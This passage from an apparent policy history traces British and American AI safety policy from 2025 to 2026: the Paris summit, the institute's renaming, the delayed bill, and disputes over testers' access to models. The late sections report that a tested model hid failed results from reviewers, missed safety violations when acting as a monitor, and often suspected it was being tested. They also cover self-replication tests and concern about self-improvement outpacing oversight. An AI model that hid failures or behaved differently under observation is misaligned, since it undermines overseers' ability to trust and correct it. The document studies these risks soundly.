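Some of the similarity came from outside both governments. Researchers at Stanford created Cybench, and the basic design of the agents came from published research. Paul Christiano had advised the British Taskforce before he joined the US institute. The testers' interest in biology, hacking and AI systems that build other AI systems matched the concerns that *Frontier AI Regulation* and other papers had set out in 2023. The two institutes drew their staff from the same small field and would probably have chosen similar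 tests even without an agreement.

The American institute learned from the British one, which counts against the view that Britain imported its policy from the White House. Harris came to London in November 2023 and asked for a wider definition of AI safety. A year later the American institute was using British software to test for a narrower set of dangers than she had described. Britain did not discover those dangers, since Biden's own order had required companies to report on biology and hacking. But Sunak's officials started testing without waiting for Washington to tell them what to test.

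## Britain's response to the change of government in Washington, 2025

President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI within hours. If British ministers had been following the White House's framing of AI safety, they would have needed a new one.

### What changed in Washington

The revocation ended the requirement that American developers report their largest training runs and their safety tests to the government. Three days later Trump signed his own order, which made American leadership in AI the aim of policy and told officials to look for actions taken under Biden's order that might hinder that aim. Neither order abolished the US institute, but its head soon stepped down and its future looked uncertain, according to Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate*.

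Vice President JD Vance set out the new American government's outlook on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park. He said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Hallam (2025) reports in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that Vance also said AI "must remain free from ideological bias" and that his government would not let anyone turn American AI into a tool for censorship. Vance wanted governments to put growth ahead of safety, whereas Kamala Harris had come to London fifteen months earlier to ask for a wider definition of AI safety.

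The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. The title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the renamed body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive reports that Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI was to be the companies' main contact in government for testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would also look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems.

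Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Lutnick's list of risks favours the first view, since the institute had spent the end of 2024 testing models for hacking and biological risks. But the list left out discrimination, which had been part of the institute's original job, and loss of control, which is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

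The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July, and it showed that American policy had changed less than Vance's speech suggested. Most of the plan was about building data centres faster, removing regulation and selling American technology abroad. It also directed NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. But it assigned CAISI to test frontier models for threats to national security, and it recommended research on making AI systems easier to understand and control.

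Britain's response in 2025 is a weaker test of its independence than it first appears. Hacking and biological weapons remained American priorities, so Britain could have kept them among its own while copying Washington. Bias, loss of control and new laws are more revealing subjects because the Trump administration rejected or played them down.

### The Paris declaration

Sixty countries, including China, India, Canada and France, signed the Paris summit's declaration on 11 February, but Britain and the United States did not. The text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) covered serving the public interest, closing digital divides between countries and advancing the United Nations' development goals. The signatories also called for AI to be safe and trustworthy, and sustainable "for people and the planet".

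A British spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the government "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but found that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". Vance thought governments were too worried about AI, while the British apparently thought the declaration did not take the dangers seriously enough. A government concerned mainly with misuse and loss of control could reasonably have found a declaration about digital divides rather thin.

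However, a thin declaration is usually easy to sign, because it does not stop anyone from doing more. Britain's complaint therefore explains why it was disappointed better than why it refused to sign. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Ministers can hardly have had a long-standing objection to inclusion either, since nine months earlier Britain had co-chaired the Seoul summit, whose declaration called for inclusivity alongside safety and innovation.

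The order of events also suggests American influence. Reports that American officials disliked the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI" were already public on Monday 10 February, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said Britain was still negotiating. He called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. On Tuesday, after Vance's speech, the Prime Minister's spokesperson said the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". That is hard to believe, because the government had a delegation at the summit. Another Downing Street statement, in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), was firmer: "This isn't about the US. This is about our own national interest."

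When Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, its national interest was hard to separate from its wish for good relations with Washington. Trump had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect Britain, so staying on good terms was plainly in the national interest. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it would keep open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

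The junior minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in March that Britain had worked hard on the summit text but could not get agreement on all of it. She said Britain had signed other agreements there, on sustainability, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on work.

In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas attributed Britain's decision not to sign in Paris to strategic alignment with the United States and an existing preference for regulating less cautiously than the EU. That preference certainly existed, as British ministers had been defending light regulation since at least 2022, but it had not stopped them from signing at Bletchley or Seoul. Britain would probably have signed in Paris, if reluctantly, had the United States done so.

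### The AI Security Institute

Kyle announced the UK institute's new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also got a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and was to work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists.

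The press release said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", wording that looks meant to reassure Washington. Bias had been in the institute's founding plan, and eWeek called the change a significant departure from the original aim of studying every kind of risk. Freedom of speech had never been in the plan. Sunak had mentioned misinformation, which is related, but a British official describing the institute's old work would have had no obvious reason to call it freedom of speech. Members of the Trump administration did link AI safety with bias and censorship. Vance had complained of both in Paris three days before the announcement, and on the day itself, in Munich, he accused European governments, including Britain's, of abandoning free speech.

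The changes may also have had causes outside Washington. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful reasoning model free of charge, and Nvidia's shares had fallen 17%. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that he had told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and that "a security risk is a security risk". In a statement to Parliament the same day, he promised to share the results with Britain's allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI could improve public services, so ministers were considering economic growth too.

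Kyle insisted that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Given the founding plan, Hogarth was exaggerating, but he was close to the truth about the joint tests of Claude and o1, which had left out discrimination while Biden was still President. The institute was apparently already doing little of the work on bias that the government publicly gave up. Kyle also told Onwurah that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for instance through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

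Kyle continued to count loss of control among the risks of AI. Citing the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads, he wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He added that Britain must not ignore this possibility as it built AI into its economy and infrastructure. Lutnick's list of "demonstrable risks" four months later did not include anything similar.

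Reactions in Britain and elsewhere focused mostly on symbolism. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* took the new name and the refusal in Paris as a hint that Britain would now rely on unfettered innovation, as the United States did. AI Now, an American research institute that is usually critical of the AI industry, worried instead that the partnership with defence scientists showed the government turning towards military uses of frontier AI, which have security weaknesses of their own.

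### The missing bill

Britain's promised law on frontier AI is the clearest case of ministers holding back a policy. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In opposition, Kyle had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" for declining to legislate. The new government repeated the promise in July 2024 in its first King's Speech, the annual statement of planned laws.

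The planned bill was fairly narrow. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, it would have required companies to give the UK institute their models for testing, which they were already doing voluntarily. A company that disliked the institute's questions or was in a hurry to release a model could no longer have refused.

Officials had expected to introduce the AI bill by the end of 2024. By March 2025 they did not expect it before the summer, "if at all", according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025). Anonymous Labour sources had said that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp*. Ministers then postponed it again. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation*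 says they wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, probably after May 2026. In September 2026 Onwurah's House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still asking the government whether it was considering any legal requirements.

Several reports of the American motive rely on the same Guardian article and its unnamed sources, so they should count as one piece of evidence. The bill was also in trouble before Trump won the election. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies that could easily go elsewhere. Kyle said in 2024 that he was dealing with companies "outspending our entire British state" on innovation, and that this called for humility and "statecraft". The second delay also had a domestic cause, because British artists and their supporters were angry about AI companies using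 the artists' work.

If Harris had won, the British government might therefore have been just as nervous about regulating American companies. But Harris had asked for laws on AI, so Labour officials would probably not have told reporters that they had delayed one to please her.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

On 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers, the Prime Minister's country house. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure.

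The two institutes appear in the last of eight items on AI, after the promotion of exports and a plan for AI models to support missions to the Moon and Mars. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the governments say they intend to advance the institutes' partnership "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes are to do this by:

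- working towards best practice in measuring AI models and setting standards for them;
- improving their understanding of what the most advanced models can do;
- exchanging staff.

Much of this resembled the 2024 memorandum, but the purpose had changed. The deal uses the word "safety" only once, about nuclear power, and does not mention joint tests or the sharing of test results. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) said the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The change may have made little difference to the institutes' scientists, since measuring what an advanced model can do also shows whether it can help with a weapon.

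The deal created no legal duties and committed no money. It was to take effect "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement from May 2025. AI cooperation under the deal therefore depended on arguments about unrelated subjects, such as food standards.

That condition became relevant within three months, when the United States suspended the deal. On 16 December Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before the deal could resume. China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) reports that the Americans were frustrated by British rules on digital services, food and industrial goods. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) quotes a British spokesperson who hoped to resume work "as quickly as possible".

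The suspension did not necessarily stop the institutes from working together. The deal says it is not meant to affect existing agreements. The 2024 memorandum was one of these, and its published summary did not link it to trade.

Talks restarted in February 2026 but made little headway on online safety or on the Digital Services Tax, a 2% charge on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes. By August, after the Americans had warned that the threat was "not a bluff", the British government was prepared to discuss the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). At the end of October Kirkwood wrote that the deal had been only partly revived, that its future was uncertain and that companies had abandoned some of the promised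 investment. British ministers still valued this kind of partnership, and in June Kyle, by then business secretary, had suggested a similar one with the EU (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

The dispute shows that Britain did not give way to Trump on everything. Ministers accepted the suspension of a deal they had celebrated rather than quickly change their food rules or scrap the tax, both of which had supporters at home. A frontier AI bill was easier to give up because it did not yet exist and hardly any voters were waiting for it.

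### What the institute went on studying

The table compares the UK institute's work before and after the new name.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Biology in the founding plan and in tests | Both on Kyle's list |
| Hacking | In the founding plan and in both joint tests | On Kyle's list, with regular measurements |
| Fraud and child abuse images | No dedicated team | New team with the Home Office |
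| Strength of safeguards | In the founding plan and in the Claude test | Still a research area |
| Loss of control | In the founding plan, but with little space in the joint reports | In Kyle's letter, with research on self-replication, alignment and control |
| Manipulation | In the founding plan, among effects on society | Large study of how AI persuades people |
| Bias | In the founding plan, but not in the joint reports | Dropped |

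Britain's AI Security Institute kept working on loss of control after the US government had lost interest in the subject, at least in public. In April 2025, two months after its name was changed from the AI Safety Institute, it released RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without help, such as obtaining computing power. In July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, with partners including Amazon, Anthropic and its Canadian counterpart. The institute still lists alignment and control among its research aims and, if anything, was publishing more on the subject after the renaming than before.

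The institute also ran large experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds and published the results in the journal *Science*. Whether chatbots can persuade voters is not exactly a question about freedom of speech, but it is close to the political subjects that the press release had seemed to rule out. The decision to fund the study suggests that officials were not anxious to avoid those subjects.

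The institute's hacking tests continued without a visible break from before Trump took office until well after the institute was renamed. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, according to institute results published in May 2026. At that rate, the tasks would become about 12 times as long in 18 months. The newest models were well ahead of the trend.

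The institute's technical staff also roughly tripled between May 2024 and late 2026. The government is unlikely to have paid for that growth if it had quietly decided to wind the work down.

Britain also continued to support the International AI Safety Report. The report has brought together more than 100 experts, and over 30 governments nominated its advisory panel, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Kyle quoted the report to MPs less than two weeks after Vance told world leaders to worry less about AI safety.

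### Followed, or changed the label?

These events can be read as Britain following Washington. The refusal in Paris, the new name and the news of the delayed bill all came within about six weeks of Trump's inauguration. The comment from Queen Mary University of London describes the refusal and the delay as reversing Labour's earlier plans, and mentions the view that ministers were trying to avoid tariffs. The sentence about bias and freedom of speech also supports this reading, because it responds to an American complaint that few people in Britain were making about the institute.

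The other reading is that ministers renamed the institute to protect its work. The Trump administration liked the word "security", and an institute with that name could keep testing models for the same dangers without seeming to oppose the administration in an American argument about censorship. The institute's later actions fit this reading well. Five months after the name change, the government put more money into alignment research, which it would not have done if it had adopted Vance's view of AI.

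There is less evidence about motive. No public document shows that Kyle or his officials feared for the institute's future and chose the new name to protect it. British taxpayers funded the institute, so Trump could not have closed it, although his government could have ended the cooperation with NIST or discouraged American companies from sharing their models. Kyle's explanation was that the new name matched "public expectations" of such a body, which is possible. The name may also have made the budget easier to defend to the Treasury and to voters who worry more about fraud than about misaligned AI.

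Britain renamed its institute before the United States did, which makes it less likely that Britain simply copied. When Kyle spoke in Munich, the US institute was still called the AI Safety Institute and had no new mission for him to imitate. He could have guessed the direction of American policy, as many people did. Still, Lutnick's later list of cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons looks much like the one Kyle gave in February, without crime and the concern about the models themselves.

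Protecting the institute's work cannot explain why ministers held back the bill, though. A law requiring companies to submit their models would have strengthened the institute, which still depends on the companies' goodwill. If the anonymous sources were right, ministers gave up legal powers over the most advanced AI, at least for a while, because a foreign government might object. That is a much bigger change than a new name, but it affected how the government planned to deal with the danger, while Kyle still described it in terms similar to Sunak's.

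The change of president could not show whether Britain was following Silicon Valley, because the main AI companies did not change their position on testing AI models when Washington did. Dario Amodei said in the press release announcing the institute's new name that Anthropic would "continue to work closely" with it.

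## Access to American models and the split over international rules, 2026

For more than a year, Anthropic kept its promise to work closely with the UK institute. In September 2026 the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give British testers their new models until American officials had tested them. The administration dropped the request within weeks, but by then the two governments were also arguing about whether the world needed common rules for AI.

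### What British testers found in Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it was not released to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to mostly American organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before criminals found them. The UK institute also got early access to test the model's capabilities.

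British testers began with "capture the flag" hacking challenges, the kind they had used in the joint tests of 2024. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level challenges. No model could solve any of these until April 2025, and at the end of 2024 the best models solved fewer than half of the much easier apprentice-level tasks.

The institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model could combine many skills, as a real attacker must, because a single challenge tests only one. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from first exploring it to controlling all of it, and the institute estimated that a human professional would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

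Three successes in ten attempts understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of working, an attacker who tries five times has about an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). Ten attempts are too few to measure the rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no human defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. In April the model failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

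These results gave British ministers evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's word. Companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, and Ian Hogarth had this problem in mind when he complained in 2023 about companies marking their own homework. But the institute could test the model only because Anthropic had given it access.

### Washington decides who gets the newest models

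At first Anthropic and OpenAI chose which organisations could use their most powerful hacking models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cites a CNBC report that by July the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, needed government approval under an arrangement called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

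At least once in 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, including Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister.

In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but did not publish it, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Without the text, an allied government could not easily tell which tests a model had to pass before the United States would share it.

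In 2023 both governments decided against licensing frontier AI. In 2026 an American administration that had campaigned against regulation was approving customers for certain models one by one, arguably a stricter control than most licensing schemes researchers had proposed. This control was also less formal, since neither the companies nor foreign governments had a published rule to appeal to.

### The request to hold models back

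Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute before the White House's request became public. The model was a successor to one that British scientists had tested in the spring. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that the new model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The company said it was working with the American government to include more partners, at home and abroad, "as quickly as possible". Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model.

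On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). President Trump met Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since July, at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates White House cybersecurity policy, had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

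The Americans gave two reasons. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that the government did this with every new frontier model.

The first reason is serious. If a new model can find an unknown flaw in software that runs American power stations, the Americans might sensibly want to repair their own systems before sharing the model, because every organisation that holds it, however friendly, is one more place from which it could leak. This argument fits Mythos 5.1, which only a few organisations had, but it fits the models launched on 22 September much less well. Once a company's customers can use a model, keeping it from government scientists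 in London does little to protect an American power station.

The second reason, unrelated to leaks, is the view that early access belongs to the country where the developer is based. On that view, Britain's record as a careful tester doesn't matter.

The British case for early access depended on timing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute had found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. A developer that learns of a weakness before release can fix it quietly, but one that learns a month later has to fix it while people may already be exploiting it. Delayed access could therefore hurt the companies too.

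Neither company explained its position. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed, but the company declined to comment. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. A loss of interest in safety is unlikely to explain Anthropic's behaviour, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly asking governments that same month to "pace the frontier".

The administration then changed its mind, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, described this as a softer stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It must have been longer for Anthropic's models, since the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 earlier in September.

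The White House did not immediately say why it had reversed the decision. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said British officials had spent weeks on the problem, and their persuasion probably helped. By late November the institute had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so it was again studying at least one of the best American models.

### Why Britain could not prevent it

The institute still depended on the companies' goodwill. British ministers could not order Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 or fine it for refusing, and they had no treaty to invoke. The 2024 memorandum covered sharing information between the institutes where laws and contracts allowed, and the Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025 created no legal duties.

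The American request was apparently voluntary too, but the White House could put much more pressure on companies than the British government could. A company that ignored the White House risked losing approval for its list of partners or facing another ban on foreign users, while one that disappointed the British government risked some criticism in Parliament.

A British law would have helped with some models and not with others. Suppose Parliament had passed the bill that Labour promised in 2024, and that it required developers to submit a model for testing before offering it in Britain:

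- Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so the duty would not have applied. The EU's AI Act has a similar limit, because it covers models that developers place on the European market.
- Claude Opus 5.5 was a commercial product. If Anthropic wanted British customers, it would have had to persuade the White House to allow the tests, or else launch later in Britain.

The law would therefore have given the companies a reason to argue Britain's case in Washington, and British officials something to trade. But only the American government or the company could give British officials access to the model that worried people most.

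Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They suggest it help build a British industry of independent AI testers, who could use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, as a common standard. They also propose research on tracing the actions of AI agents and on "verification", or ways to check what a developer is doing without having to trust it. This work would be useful and would not need White House permission. But a tester who sees a model only after its release cannot warn ministers in advance, which is what the institute was created to do.

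The dispute also helps distinguish two versions of the import explanation. From 2023 to 2025 the American government and American AI companies both allowed British testing, so it was hard to know whose consent mattered more. In September 2026 a company that still seemed to favour outside scrutiny did what the government asked. The American government can cut off the evidence Britain gets from testing, even if Britain shares ideas with Anthropic and OpenAI.

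### The American position at the G20

In 2026 the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Britain, became the main place where governments argued about international AI rules. The United States chaired it that year, and Britain was due to take over for 2027.

On 1 September, G20 ministers began a two-day meeting in North Carolina. A White House official said beforehand that the United States would urge members not to create new institutions to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, hosted the meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia attended in person, and Elon Musk joined by video. Canada wanted a balance between innovation and public safety.

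Stan points out that the Americans were objecting to the bodies that might write rules, not proposing milder rules of their own. This is a shrewd negotiating approach because a country that dislikes one rule has to argue about its contents, may lose, and will face another proposal the following year. There is less to argue about if no organisation exists to draft rules.

The G20 cannot compel its members, so it could not have set up a regulator with real powers. Its agreed language still matters because officials quote it at home. A British minister would find it slightly harder to get a law on frontier AI passed if Britain had just endorsed a text warning against strict rules.

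The meeting seems to have produced such a text. Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026) reports that the members approved American-backed guidelines for "flexible" governance of AI and that China signed on. Moveable Feed is a commentator's newsletter, so it is not the strongest source, but if the account is right, Britain presumably approved the guidelines too.

Three weeks later Burnham announced that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. According to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026), he also argued that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI. The two positions could partly be reconciled, since countries can agree on principles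 without building an institution. But in November Trump rejected global regulation of AI, which left less room for a compromise.

At home, the Trump administration was becoming more willing to make demands of AI companies. Trump had scrapped President Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, but on 9 October 2026 his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements and that this seemed to be changing.

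These decisions suggest that the administration was divided. The National Cyber Director's office wanted British testers to wait, but within weeks the White House had overruled or persuaded it. Lutnick and Kratsios were warning other countries against oversight while the task force was introducing some. Officials responsible for security evidently saw more need for control than those promoting American technology abroad.

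A single view could also explain most of the administration's actions. It may think that powerful AI needs government control, and want that control to stay American, informal and easy to change. An administration with that view would approve customer lists, keep its testing framework private, collect incident reports and oppose any international body that might do the same work. The view does not explain the October reversal on British access.

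### Burnham's statement of 30 November

Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that countries must agree on a core principle, "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He said he would try to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency. He had been mayor of Greater Manchester before he became Prime Minister.

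Burnham's immediate concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. I. J. Good described this process in 1965. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives Burnham's view that it would be a "tipping point", after which people might no longer understand or control how AI develops. Sunak had treated loss of control as a more distant possibility.

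Burnham proposed four guardrails. The table sets them beside earlier policies in each country.

| Guardrail | Earlier British policy | Earlier American policy |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can intervene | Loss of control as a main subject of the 2023 summit | "Evasion of human control" in Biden's order; research on control in Trump's 2025 plan |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Voluntary reporting in the list of October 2023 | Compulsory test reports under Biden; incident reports from October 2026 |
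| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | The UK institute's tests since 2023 | Outside testing in the White House commitments |
| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the wrong hands | Preventing misuse, in the list of October 2023 | Building AI for problems such as cancer, in the White House commitments |

Each guardrail has precedents in both countries, but most are too general to show that anyone borrowed them. Trump's task force had demanded incident reporting seven weeks before Burnham asked for it. The closest precedent for the promise to develop AI for science and medicine is the only American commitment of 2023 that British officials left out of their own list.

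The most ambitious proposal came in an aside, when Burnham told the committee that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". An inspector inside a company could watch how it trains and uses its models, including any it never releases. Pre-deployment testing doesn't cover this, and the gap may matter more as companies use unreleased models to build the next ones. Inspectors would still need an American company's permission to work inside it.

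He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defences, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A week before the hearing, an attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham thought the attackers had probably used AI. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

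He did not announce a law on frontier AI. Britain would seek an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Sunak had taken the same approach in 2023, with a summit first and legislation later, if at all.

### The institute's letter

Burnham supported his warning with a four-page letter from the institute, dated the day before the hearing and published that afternoon. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the institute's director and research director, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

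The letter's argument, which Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, describes in some detail, runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies already use AI to build new models, and this seems to be speeding up the work.
2. If the trend continues, AI systems will make more of the decisions in that work, and people will have less time to assess each new model.
3. Nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, and there is no good evidence that current safety methods will work on more capable ones.
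4. The pace of development could therefore rise while the ability to monitor it falls.

For the first step, de Zoete and Burnikell used figures from American companies. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI had valued its research agents' use of AI in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. The OpenAI figure measures how much AI the agents used, which can differ from how much useful work they did. If a researcher earns $25,000 a month and her agents use $50,000 worth of AI, they have not necessarily done twice as much useful work as she has, because they may have spent most of that money on ideas that failed.

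They had British evidence for the third step. The institute's testers found that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from people reviewing its work. When the model acted as a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it read, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Perhaps it accepted the excuses it found there. The result is discouraging for companies that hope to use AI to supervise AI.

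The model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, which recalls Nick Bostrom's warning about machines that behave well while people are watching. Testers can no longer assume that a model acts during a test as it would in ordinary use, although the suspicion alone does not show that the model behaved better because of it.

The letter was more cautious than some of the coverage. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), also from Reuters, attributes to the institute the claim that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". According to the hearing transcript, Burnham added those words himself after reading out a passage in which the institute called the outcome highly uncertain.

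### Where Burnham said his ideas came from

Burnham was unusually open about his influences. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the Prime Minister said that his intervention had come from the institute and from conversations with the AI companies and other leaders. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to Altman. He said that "even they are becoming worried" that AI was accelerating without "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase".

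Burnham's use of "guardrails" is poor evidence of American influence. Downing Street had used the word after Sunak's meeting with Google in May 2023, and a committee of MPs had called its November report *Guardrails for growth*. Burnham was more likely using the President's vocabulary out of tact, because he wanted Trump's support for an international agreement that Trump had just rejected in principle. He said he hoped everyone would be "talking the same language".

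The institute is the most British of the sources he named, and he gave Sunak credit for creating it. But he had announced his G20 plan in September, and the institute's letter reached him only the day before the hearing, which suggests that his policy did not begin with the letter. The letter better explains the urgency of his language. The institute's staff had presumably been briefing him for some time.

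The companies' influence is easier to see than it was in 2023, because Burnham mentioned it unprompted. He said that some people in the AI companies thought intervention was needed, and much of the evidence about self-improvement came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders need a company's help to measure how much of its research AI is doing. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning Burnham, raised this problem at the hearing, complaining that Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator had recently written about the company's use of AI.

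Burnham seems to have changed his mind about AI in office. He admitted that he had needed persuading to give it its own cabinet minister, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. He also called it "unbelievable" how much the subject had grown in importance since July, which drew scorn in WhatsApp groups from colleagues who knew more about technology. His initial reluctance makes the change better evidence of outside influence than if he had already been worried. But cyberattacks, officials, MPs and company heads all gave him reason to take AI more seriously, and the record doesn't show how much each influenced him.

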